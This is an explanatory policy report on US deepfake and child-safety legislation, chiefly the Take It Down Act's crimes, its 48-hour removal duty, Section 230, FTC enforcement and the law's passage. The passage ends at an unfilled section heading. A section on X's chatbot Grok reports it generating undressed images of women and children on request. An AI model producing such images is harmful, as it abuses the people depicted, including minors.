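# Child-safety and anti-deepfake legislation in the US Congress as a test of whether AI harms can be regulated

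## What would count as successful regulation of an AI harm?

The United States Congress has passed very little law aimed at harms from artificial intelligence (AI), and most of what it has passed, or come close to passing, concerns sexual deepfakes and children's safety online. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it falsely appears to show a real person. Some campaigners see this work as a model, including Fight for the Future, which says in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that one pending deepfake bill "models what good AI legislation actually looks like". The broader claim that this work shows Congress can regulate AI harms has two parts. The first is that Congress has dealt with these particular harms, and the second is that what worked for them would also work for others, such as election deception or discrimination by hiring software. Judging either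 part requires first deciding what would count as success.

As of early December 2026, one measure is law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or forged, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue those responsible, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026 but has had no House vote (Semblen, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*). The NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorised deepfakes more generally, cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June (Manfredi, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*). The two chambers have rival texts on children's online safety. The House passed a package by 267 votes to 117 in June, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting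 up a Senate fight*, notes that it lacks a provision senators call essential, a duty of care, which would legally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent named harms when designing a product. A Senate committee then unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*) and advanced other bills the same day, including proposals on AI chatbots.

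### Four tests

Enactment is the easiest test to check, because anyone can look up whether and when both chambers passed the same text and the president signed it.

A law is enforced when prosecutors bring charges under it, an agency opens cases against companies, or victims win damages. The evidence is public but hard to interpret, because few cases can mean that everyone is complying or that nobody is looking for violations. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how many complaints came in and what happened to them.

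The public presumably wants a measurable fall in the harm, which is the hardest of the four to show. Much of the conduct is hidden, and a count of removed images goes up when reporting gets easier, even if people are making fewer of them. Showing a fall that the law caused requires a baseline from before the law, the same measurement afterwards, and some way to separate the law's effect from other changes, including the spread of better image generators. Paris Hilton, who has lobbied for the DEFIANCE Act, said in November that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, as CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). That figure gives a sense of the problem's size, but there is no earlier count to compare it with, so it can't be used to tell whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

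Congress has distinguished enforcement from results. When it rewrote the law on sexual images of children in 2003, it ordered the attorney general to report every two years on prosecutions and to supply "an outcome-based measurement of performance". The order is still in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*.

The last test is whether a law survives in court without too much harm to lawful speech and privacy. California's AB 2655 passed the first test but failed this one. It would have required large social media platforms to remove deepfakes of political candidates that users reported close to an election. Elon Musk's company X and others challenged the law, and Judge John A. Mendez ruled in their favor in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He held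 that Section 230, a federal statute, overrode the state law, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

A law that survives a lawsuit may still have unacceptable side effects, though. If a platform can be penalized for leaving a picture up but not for deleting it, it has good reason to delete whatever anyone complains about, including news photographs and consensual images. A rule that keeps children off a service may require every adult to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document. Even if a judge upheld both rules, a reasonable person could still think these side effects too serious. How much is tolerable is a value judgement that evidence can inform but not settle.

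Passing the first test, enactment, is weak evidence that a law will pass the others, mostly because votes measure the popularity of its aim. The Take It Down Act passed the House by 409 votes to 2, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's analysis *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025). The margin is good evidence that few members wanted to be on record against the bill, but it is no evidence about the enforcing agency's staffing, the behaviour of anonymous forgers overseas, or how the law would fare under the First Amendment. Sometimes making a bill easier to pass also makes it less effective, because the quickest way to gather votes is to drop the clause that would have burdened companies. Several senators called the House's children's package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears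 Panel*. If they are right, passing the package would meet the first test but do little for children.

A law can also go untested for years. Congress created a right to sue over leaked intimate images in 2022. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a May 2025 report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, identified no reported court decision on a free-speech defence to such a suit.

### How a bill becomes law, or fails to

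The House has 435 voting members and the Senate 100, and both must pass identical text. After a member introduces a bill, it normally goes to a committee that handles the subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the bill and vote to send it to the full chamber. Committee approval moves a bill forward, but most of the chamber's members have not yet voted on it, and the chamber's leaders don't have to schedule a vote.

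In the Senate a contested bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate. An uncontested one can pass by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. Party leaders check for objections in advance, an informal process that the Congressional Research Service (2009) describes as "clearance" or "hotlining". The DEFIANCE Act passed by unanimous consent. The Lobby News' tracker page, *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, shows that the Senate took the bill from its Judiciary Committee, passed it and sent it to the House on a single day, 13 January 2026. Unanimous consent shows that no senator chose to block a bill, which is weaker evidence of support than a hundred votes in favor. It also makes blocking a bill easy, because one objection is enough. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI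 safety bills that month.

House leaders have much tighter control. They can bring up a bill under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires the support of two thirds of those voting. Most other bills need a special rule from the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, and can then pass by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2018) describes the Rules Committee as effectively an arm of the majority party's leadership, so the same few leaders control both routes. Members can force a vote against the leaders' wishes if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but that requires members of the majority to defy their own Speaker in public.

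When the DEFIANCE Act reached the House, it was "held at the desk" instead of being referred to a committee. ProQuest's *Hold the bill at the desk* defines this status as leaving a bill available for immediate consideration by the full chamber. The bill faces no committee hearing, but no date has been set for the House to consider it. Fight for the Future maintains that the only remaining obstacle is whether Speaker Mike Johnson brings the bill to the floor. Campaigners have reason to simplify, and the president would still have to sign the bill, but they are right about the House procedure.

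Each Congress lasts two years, and its unfinished bills lapse when it ends. The current one, the 119th, convened on 3 January 2025 and ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced and voted on again in both chambers, so the Senate would have to pass the DEFIANCE Act a second time. According to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), which relays a Politico report, Congress had less than three scheduled weeks left on 30 November and had to avert a government shutdown by 11 December. The article's list of unfinished business includes the annual defence bill and college athletics but none of the deepfake or child-safety bills. These bills could still pass, because leaders can attach a small bill to a large one that has to pass. The 2022 right to sue became law this way, as part of a government spending act.

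If a bill lapses without a vote, its sponsors can try again under new leaders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and will control the floor from January, with Hakeem Jeffries set to become Speaker.

### Section 230, the FTC and preemption

Nearly every bill in this field has to deal with Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It stops courts from holding an online service liable for content that somebody else provided, so a person whom a user humiliates on a social network can sue the user but usually not the network. Judges often dismiss suits against services before anyone has argued the merits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022). Section 230 does not cover content that the service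 created or helped to develop, so an AI company whose model generated a picture has a weaker claim to immunity than a site that only hosts it.

Section 230 exempts federal criminal law but has no similarly broad exception for federal civil claims or state-law claims. This difference explains much about how lawmakers draft bills. A new federal crime applies to platforms despite Section 230, although prosecutors must still prove that a platform acted knowingly. A new right to sue is subject to Section 230's protections unless Congress writes an exception, because courts are reluctant to find that a later statute implicitly repealed an earlier one.

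The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal consumer protection agency. Its broadest power is to act against businesses for unfair or deceptive practices. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither standard mentions AI, which is partly why they are useful. The FTC does not have to wait for a chatbot law to pursue a chatbot company that lies about its safeguards.

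Under its general power, the FTC typically responds to a first offence by obtaining an order to stop, and fines follow only if the company breaks that order. If a company knowingly violates a specific FTC rule, however, the agency can immediately ask a court for civil penalties. Congress therefore often declares that breaking a new statute counts as breaking such a rule, as it did for the platform duties in the Take It Down Act. Companies have also sometimes raised Section 230 as a defence in FTC cases, with what the Congressional Research Service calls "varying degrees of success". Private people cannot sue under the FTC's statute, so a victim has no case of her own under it if the commissioners decline to act. This is why bills' sponsors fight over a private right of action, which lets the injured person, and not only the government, go to court.

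Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. Congress can instead choose to preserve state law. Under a 1988 provision on obscenity over cable television, no federal law is meant to "interfere with or preempt the power of the States" in that area. The DEFIANCE Act would preserve any state law that protects victims at least as well as it does.

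Whether a federal law preempts state laws matters because the states acted first. By August 2025 all fifty states and the District of Columbia had some protection against nonconsensual intimate imagery, or NCII (sexual or nude images of a person, real or forged, shared without their consent). A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could leave people worse off than no federal law. Politicians can also offer preemption in exchange for other legislation. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification, over the objections of free-speech groups, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. A member of Congress's vote on such a deal would reveal little about their view of deepfakes.

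### What federal law covered before 2025

Congress already had law to build on, especially for protecting children. Section 2256 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions for chapter*, broadly defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which federal statutes call child pornography. The definition covers images produced using a real minor, computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor engaged in sexual conduct, and images "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in such conduct. An image is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would take the child for an actual one. Congress added the wording about altered images in 1996, long before phone apps could make them, and the "indistinguishable" standard in 2003, after the Supreme Court had rejected a looser phrase.

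Drawings, cartoons and paintings fall outside the "indistinguishable" standard, but section 1466A of the same title covers many of them. It bans obscene sexual depictions of minors. Obscenity is a narrow legal category of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect. The section separately bans certain graphic depictions that lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The prosecutor does not have to show that the child exists.

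Even these two sections left a gap. Both depend on "sexually explicit conduct", which means a real or simulated sexual act or a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. A forged picture of a teenager simply standing naked might not meet that definition.

Adults had much less protection. As of April 2022, no federal crime specifically targeted NCII. That year Congress created a civil remedy, section 6851 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. It lets people sue anyone who disclosed an intimate image of them while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that they had not consented. Agreeing to be photographed does not count as agreeing to distribution. Plaintiffs can recover actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. They can also ask the court to order the defendant to stop and to let them use a pseudonym. There are exceptions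 for most commercial pornography, good-faith reports to the police and matters of public concern. The 2022 provision has a better claim to be the first federal statute to target such imagery directly than the 2025 Take It Down Act, which Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* describes as the first. The Take It Down Act added a federal crime and a duty on platforms.

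The 2022 text does not mention forged or altered images. Suppose that in 2024 a man copied a clothed photograph of a 30-year-old colleague from a social network, used an app to turn it into a fake nude, and posted the result on a forum under her name. The CSAM statutes would not have applied, because she was an adult. Federal obscenity law probably would not have applied either, because a plain nude is rarely obscene. Federal laws on threats, extortion and harassment could have applied only if he had also threatened, extorted or harassed her.

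Her remaining option was to sue. The statute requires an image showing the uncovered body "of an identifiable individual", and this image combined her face with an AI-generated body. She could have argued that the law protects anyone whose body appears "in whole or in part" and whose face is recognisable. He could have replied that he had disclosed nothing intimate about her. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service called the point "not settled", so she would have had to pay a lawyer without knowing whether the statute covered her.

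Her other options were no better. Section 230 protected the forum. The FTC could not act against him because it polices businesses. The right of publicity, a mostly state-law doctrine that the law firm Wiley reviews in *Is This Real?* (2026), guards against unauthorised commercial use of a person's likeness, and he had sold nothing. New York's law expressly covered altered images, but elsewhere her protection depended on how her state had worded its statute. If she had been 16 and the forgery sexually explicit, the picture would have been child pornography under a federal definition that was by then 28 years old.

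## What does the Take It Down Act do, and how did it become law?

In 2024, a man who posted a forged nude of an adult colleague had probably committed no federal crime, and the forum that hosted the picture had no federal duty to remove it. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made posting such a picture a federal crime and required platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal part took effect on signing in May 2025. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare for the removal duty, which began on 19 May 2026.

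### The crime

Every publication offence in the Act requires that a person knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable individual using an "interactive computer service", a term that covers most websites and apps.

The Act does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court could read the word as making something available to the public. On that reading, someone who sends a picture to one friend by direct message has not published it. At least one federal court has treated direct messages as publishing under another section of the same communications statute, but judges often resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. How courts interpret the word will affect school cases in particular, because a picture can reach most of a class through private messages.

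The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law that created a right to sue. Roughly, the image must show uncovered genitals or a female nipple, certain displays of sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. A forged picture of a woman in a bikini may therefore fall outside the law, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out in CyberScoop's *Elon Musk is playing with fire*. The Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate image, so the article seems mistaken in suggesting that she could rely on the ban on digital forgeries instead.

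To count as a digital forgery, an image must also be able to fool a reasonable person who looks at it as a whole. A crude collage or a cartoon would not qualify. The forger can have used AI, older editing software or some other technology, and need not have started from a real photograph. Congress did not address labels, so a defendant could argue that a picture stamped "AI-generated" would not fool a reasonable person.

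A person is identifiable, even if she is not named, if she appears at least partly in the image and her face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, is displayed with it.

The remaining elements depend on whether the person shown is an adult. For a real image of an adult, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was made or obtained. For a forgery, the prosecutor must prove that the person shown did not consent to its publication. Consent means a voluntary and conscious authorization, free from force, fraud or coercion. Agreeing to the creation of an image, or sending it to somebody privately, does not establish consent to its publication.

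In both adult cases the prosecutor must also show that the person depicted had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The defendant must also have intended to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or the publication must have caused it. Sponsors included actual harm as an alternative because people who post such pictures of strangers often have no particular wish to hurt them.

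If the person shown is under 18, the prosecutor does not have to prove privacy, lack of consent or lack of public concern. But the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Actual harm without that intent is not enough. This makes the offence harder to prove in one respect for a child than for an adult, although a jury could often infer the intent from the posting itself.

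The Act excludes images that already count as child pornography or as obscene depictions of minors under title 18, where the sentences are much heavier. Its offences involving minors therefore matter most for images that show only nudity, which the older statutes might not cover.

The act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish an image in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The wording does not expressly require the image to exist. That could matter in extortion cases, because some extortionists begin by pretending to have sexual pictures, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Report 119-82* (2025). The maximum prison terms are as follows.

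| Offence | Adult shown | Minor shown |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Publishing a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

Judges can impose a fine, a prison sentence or both. For the publication offences, they must also order restitution to the victim and forfeiture of the material, any proceeds and personal property used to commit the crime.

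The act makes exceptions for lawful police and intelligence work and for sharing an image in good faith with the police, in court proceedings, for medical, scientific or educational purposes, or to report unlawful content. Someone who receives an unsolicited image may also share it to get help, and anyone may share an image in a reasonable attempt to help the person shown.

The Act also makes an exception for anyone who publishes an intimate image "of himself or herself". The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) treats this as a loophole. A man who posts a video of himself having sex with a former partner could argue that the exception protects him because he is in the video too. A judge might well reject a reading that defeats so much of the law's purpose, but Congress could have prevented the argument by adding "and no one else".

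### Notice and removal

Many victims value getting the picture offline quickly more than a prosecution months later. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, said that young victims often describe removal as the most important thing to them (Mithani, 2025, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Poised To Become Law*). The same article cites research from October 2024 which found that X removed intimate images reported as copyright violations but not those reported as nonconsensual.

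The removal duty applies to a "covered platform", meaning a website, app or online service that serves the public and meets one of two conditions. Either it primarily provides a forum for material from its users, including messages, videos, images, games and audio, or it publishes, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of its business. The duty covers platforms of any size and includes nonprofit organizations, even though most of them are normally outside the Federal Trade Commission's reach.

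Congress excluded broadband providers, email, and services that mainly offer content they select themselves, with only incidental comments or chat. A newspaper site with a comment section would normally fall into the last group. A site whose business is nonconsensual imagery cannot use that exclusion.

A valid request must be in writing and come from the person shown or someone authorized to act for her. It needs a physical or electronic signature, contact details and enough information for the platform to find the image. It must also include a brief statement that she believes in good faith the image is nonconsensual, with any information that would help the platform determine this. She does not have to supply a police report, a court order or proof of identity.

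The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". A cropped or recolored version is arguably not identical. The Act also doesn't expressly require platforms to scan new uploads for pictures they have already removed. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC encourages them to do so with hashing, which turns a file into a digital fingerprint that software can compare with others.

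The guidance goes beyond the statute in other ways. It recommends giving each request a tracking number and telling the requester whether the platform removed the picture and, if not, why. It also stresses that people without an account need an easy way to file a request.

A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful, as long as the circumstances made unlawful publication apparent. But if it leaves an image up, it risks an FTC case, because failure to "reasonably comply" counts as breaking an FTC rule and can bring a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

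Section 230 could complicate an FTC case against a platform. It contains no exception for the Take It Down Act's removal requirement, and the Act does not add one. A platform could therefore ask a judge to dismiss the case, and the FTC would have to argue that the Act implicitly limits Section 230.

The second question is whether the removal duty covers deepfakes at all. The criminal part of the Act lists "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service says a court could conclude that the duty excludes forgeries. The FTC reads it as including them, which seems the stronger reading because a forgery is by definition an intimate visual depiction, though Congress could easily have named forgeries in both parts.

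### One forged picture, from posting to removal

Suppose that in October 2026 a 17-year-old boy runs a 16-year-old classmate's yearbook photograph through a "nudify" app, which generates a fake nude from a clothed picture. The app produces a realistic image of her standing naked. He has not yet broken the Take It Down Act, because he has only made the image. If it showed a sexual act, making it could be a crime under the child pornography statutes.

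At 8 p.m. he posts it publicly on a social network with her name and a joke about her body. If he meant to humiliate her, he has now committed the federal offence. Since he is a minor, federal prosecutors would probably leave him to the state's juvenile system. The social network does not yet have to do anything about this picture, and the Act does not require it to search for intimate images. It must already have a process for requesting removal and a clear, plain-language notice explaining that process.

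Overnight other students repost the picture, and each of them could commit the same offence if they have the required intent. The exception for helping the person shown protects a friend who sends the picture to the victim so that she can report it.

The victim's mother submits a request on her behalf at 8 a.m. on Tuesday. She signs it electronically, pastes the link, states that her daughter did not consent and leaves her phone number. The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request, so the deadline is 8 a.m. on Thursday. If she had forgotten the link and the platform couldn't find the image without it, the request would probably have been invalid and would not have started the 48 hours. The Act doesn't require the platform to tell her about the mistake, although the FTC's guidance encourages platforms to explain why they have left a picture up.

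By Thursday morning the platform must find the picture, decide whether the request is valid and, if it is, remove the post and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. It does not have to consult the boy. The girl's mother does not have to report each repost separately, but she might have to send a new request for a cropped version, and she would have to contact any other platform to which the picture had spread.

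If the picture is still up on Thursday afternoon, she can complain to the FTC, which opened a complaint site when the duty took effect (FTC, 2026). The Act does not let her sue the platform, and it does not require the agency to take up her complaint. If the picture comes down on time and another student uploads it again on Friday, she will probably need to file a second request.

### What the text leaves out

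The statute punishes only publishing the images and threatening to publish them. A person who makes forged nudes of adult acquaintances and keeps them on a laptop has not violated it, and neither has a programmer merely by writing the software. Supporters have sometimes described the law as broader than this. Representative María Elvira Salazar, who led the House version, said in January 2026 that it was illegal to "make, share, OR keep" such images up on a platform, according to TechYes. The House committee's report also refers to the "creation and publication" of the images as a crime.

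The Act does not give the person shown a right to sue the forger or the platform. A court can order restitution, but only after a prosecutor wins a criminal case. The DEFIANCE Act is meant to provide a right to sue over forgeries.

The Take It Down Act gives few protections to users whose posts are removed. It does not require platforms to tell them why a picture was removed, and it has no counter-notice process for disputing the removal. It also has no penalty for filing a false request, though other laws, such as those on fraud, might apply in an extreme case. Under American copyright law, by contrast, a user can dispute a removal request by sending a counter-notice, after which the service can restore the material unless the copyright owner goes to court. Copyright law also allows damages against people who knowingly make false claims.

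There are reasons to leave out some of these safeguards. A counter-notice procedure could force a victim to argue with the person who humiliated her, and perhaps to give him her contact details. The threat of penalties could deter a frightened teenager from filing a genuine request. But these concerns do not explain why the Act has no penalty for knowingly impersonating a victim, and they do not rule out letting a platform hear an appeal after it removes the image.

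### When the service's own AI makes the image

The Act's drafters mainly had in mind a user who makes an image and a separate platform that hosts it. Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, did not fit this arrangement because the images it made appeared on X itself. Around the start of 2026, users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs.

The statute does not clearly rule out charges against the company or Musk, although CyberScoop's article argues that prosecutors could charge only the users who typed the prompts. The Act applies to "any person", which in federal law normally includes companies, and Section 230 offers no protection from federal criminal charges. The Act's defence for services that merely give access to a network does not cover creating content. The main difficulty is probably proving that the company acted "knowingly". A prosecutor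 would need evidence that it was aware of the images or had deliberately avoided finding out. This is hard to prove for any particular picture when an automated system posts thousands without an employee seeing them, although repeated warnings to the company would help.

In civil cases the dispute is about who created the image. Jain argued that Grok at least helped to create the pictures, so they may not be the user content that Section 230 protects. X could reply that the user chose the photograph, wrote the instruction and used Grok as a tool. But Section 230 withholds immunity from anyone responsible for creating content even "in part", and X seems to meet that description if Grok generates a naked body that was not in the original photograph. Even if a court agreed, a victim would still need another law that gave her the right to sue.

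The removal duty applies to Grok's pictures once they appear on X, because X is a forum for user content. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a separate app that privately returns a fake nude to its user. Such an app isn't a forum and may not have published anything, so it would be covered only if its regular business included making nonconsensual intimate images available. The day after the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) prepared warning letters to "nudify" services on the basis that they could be covered platforms. Even if the FTC is right, a right to request removal is of little use to a woman who doesn't know the picture exists.

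### From two schools to the president's desk

The bill grew out of two school cases from October 2023. Classmates of Elliston Berry in Aledo, Texas, and Francesca Mani in Westfield, New Jersey, used AI tools to make fake nudes of girls at their schools. According to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025), the students had taken public photographs from social media profiles, and the resulting outrage led to a congressional hearing.

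At that hearing, on 26 June 2024, Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, told the Senate Commerce Committee that Snapchat had taken nearly nine months to remove the images despite repeated requests. Her testimony appears in a memorandum to House members by Slade Bond (2025), a former Justice Department official who supported the bill. The 48-hour limit can be read as a response to this delay.

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI forgeries of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X, which temporarily blocked searches for her name. The case drew national attention and showed that even one of the most famous people in the world could not stop such images from circulating. In one way, the school cases were more useful to the bill's sponsors, because they involved ordinary teenagers and a specific platform failure that a law could correct.

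Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2024. More than 60 organizations supported it by the time the Commerce Committee approved it unanimously that summer, according to the committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The full Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, supported punishing the people who shared the images but feared that the removal duty could threaten encryption. He nevertheless chose not to object, as he explained in the Congressional Record (2024). That decision mattered more than an ordinary vote because a single objection would have blocked passage by unanimous consent.

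The bill then nearly became law as part of a government spending package. Leaders of both parties had included it in the December 2024 text, but Musk campaigned against the package on X and Republicans replaced it with a shorter one. Democrats later blamed him for the loss of the Take It Down Act, and Axios' *Former Biden official works to squash deepfakes bill worries* (2025) also describes him as helping to sink the package. However, he campaigned against the package as a whole, and these accounts do not show that he was trying to stop this bill. The episode shows that a popular measure attached to a large package can fail because of an argument about something else.

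The sponsors had to start again in the new Congress. Salazar introduced the House version on 22 January 2025, and the Senate passed its own on 13 February, again by unanimous consent. On 3 March the First Lady, Melania Trump, held a roundtable at the Capitol with victims, including Berry and Mani (Flom, 2025, *House Sends Bill Banning Deepfake and Revenge Porn to President's Desk*). Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also attended (Senate Commerce Committee, *House Leaders Pledge to Advance 'Take It Down' Act*). The First Lady's support therefore brought the bill both publicity and the attention of the men who controlled its route through the House.

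Large technology companies supported the bill too. By April 2025 more than 120 companies and organizations had endorsed it, including Meta, Google, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Fraternal Order of Police, according to the Problem Solvers Caucus, a bipartisan group of House members. The bill did not give victims a right to sue the technology companies or require the companies to screen uploads, and it protected them when they removed images in good faith. These terms may help explain their support, though an endorsement is poor evidence of a company's motives.

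The House committee considered the bill on 8 April. Guthrie wanted to keep the Senate's exact text, because any amendment would have sent the bill back to the Senate. Democrats still offered five amendments, which Broadband Breakfast's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House Commerce, But Not Without a Fight* (2025) describes in detail. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed a safeguard against people who impersonate victims to file false requests. The committee rejected it by voice vote and voted 31 to 20 against attaching the Kids Online Safety Act.

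An amendment from Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, failed 28 to 22. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would have clarified that the bill covered both real images and forgeries, while Mithani describes it as protecting material in the public interest. It may have done both, and either change would have settled a question that the final text left open.

The committee approved the bill without amendment by 49 votes to 1, with only Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, opposed. The House debated it on 28 April under suspension of the rules. Most speakers talked about children. Guthrie spoke about Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from his district who had died after an online extortion scheme. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said that 15 percent of high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes of pupils at their school during the 2023–24 school year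 (Congressional Record, 2025).

Some speakers exaggerated the gap in existing law. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, described a teacher who had used AI to make explicit images from students' yearbook photographs, and said such AI-generated content was not illegal. But federal law had covered sexually explicit forgeries of identifiable minors since 1996. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected a First Amendment defence in a case about an image that put a child's likeness on someone else's nude body, a ruling cited in Bond's own memorandum. The Act did more to add protection for adults, who received much less attention in the debate.

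The House passed the bill 409 to 2. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who voted against it, called it "ripe for abuse", as Brown reported.

### Objections before passage

The main civil liberties groups mostly accepted the case for punishing people who publish nonconsensual images, but they objected to the removal duty. Their most general complaint was that the duty would lead platforms to delete lawful pictures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the duty covered far more material than the crime did, potentially including any image with sexual content. A platform with 48 hours to respond would find it safer to delete a picture than to check the complaint.

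The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of image-based abuse, shared this concern. It gave the example of a journalist's photographs of a topless protest on a public street, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Its opposition is notable because its president, the law professor Mary Anne Franks, had spent years trying to make such abuse a crime. Franks wrote that the Act used much of the language of a model law she first drafted in 2013, but she called the removal provision a "poison pill" that would probably hurt victims more than help them, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *A Victory for Survivors or Bittersweet News*.

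In a memorandum aimed largely at hesitant Democrats, Bond replied that the critics had misread the bill. He pointed out that the bill's definition of an intimate image applies to the removal duty as well as the crime. He also argued that the 2022 law the definition comes from has exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern.

Bond was right about the definition, which answers EFF's broadest claim. A picture of a clothed couple kissing is not an intimate image, so a platform can refuse to remove it without breaking the law. His point about the exceptions is much weaker, because the Take It Down Act borrows only the definition from the 2022 law, and the exceptions are not part of that definition but limits on the right to sue. In the topless protest example, the criminal offence would not apply if the woman had chosen to expose herself in public or if the protest was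 a matter of public concern. But the removal duty depends only on whether the picture is intimate and whether she consented to its publication, so she could demand its removal from a news photographer's account.

Before the law took effect, nobody could test how often platforms would delete lawful pictures, but there was some evidence that they could make this mistake. Mithani reports that the social network Bluesky removed forged images of Trump and Musk early in 2025, then restored them after recognizing that they were part of a news event. Bond's final argument was that the harm to victims would outweigh the loss of some lawful commercial speech. That is a reasonable position, but it concedes that there could be a loss.

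End-to-end encrypted services raised a more technical problem, because only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company carrying it cannot see the pictures it contains. A coalition led by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) told the Senate in February that the bill could give such companies "an impossible obligation", or push them to scan content in ways that would break the encryption. In April it asked the House to change the bill (*Fix the TAKE IT DOWN Act to Protect Encryption*, 2025). The coalition had a point about the drafting, because Congress exempted email by name but not private messaging or cloud storage.

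Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied in committee that the duty applied only to "forums", which she understood to exclude private messages. Her reading is plausible, but the definition of a covered platform lists "messages" among the kinds of user content a forum can carry. The FTC's later guidance names messaging platforms among the services that may be covered, which makes her assurance less reliable. An encrypted service could still argue that it had complied as far as was reasonable, because it could not find the material it was asked to delete. No member offered an amendment at that meeting to exempt encrypted services, although a short one could have settled the matter.

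Critics also worried about selective enforcement, because the FTC would decide which platforms to pursue. Trump had removed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. In a statement quoted in *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed*, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative accused the FTC's chair of politicizing the agency and promising to punish platforms on ideological grounds. The initiative feared that the FTC might penalize unfriendly platforms while letting friendly ones ignore their duties.

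Trump illustrated this concern when he promised to sign the bill in an address to Congress. He said he would use it for himself too, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online", according to Boing Boing's *Congress passes non-consensual image ban, Trump says he'll use to censor critics* (2025). He may have been joking. Most criticism of a president contains no nudity, so the Act would give him no right to have it removed, but a platform that wanted to stay on good terms with his administration might remove it anyway.

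Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, proposed delaying the bill until the two commissioners were back in office. John James, a Michigan Republican, called this a "thinly veiled delay tactic", and the committee rejected it 28 to 22. Soto's amendment would have made help for victims depend on a separate constitutional dispute, so James had grounds for opposing it. But his reply did not address what would happen if the agency enforced the law against some platforms and ignored others.

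## Has the Take It Down Act been enforced, and has the harm fallen?

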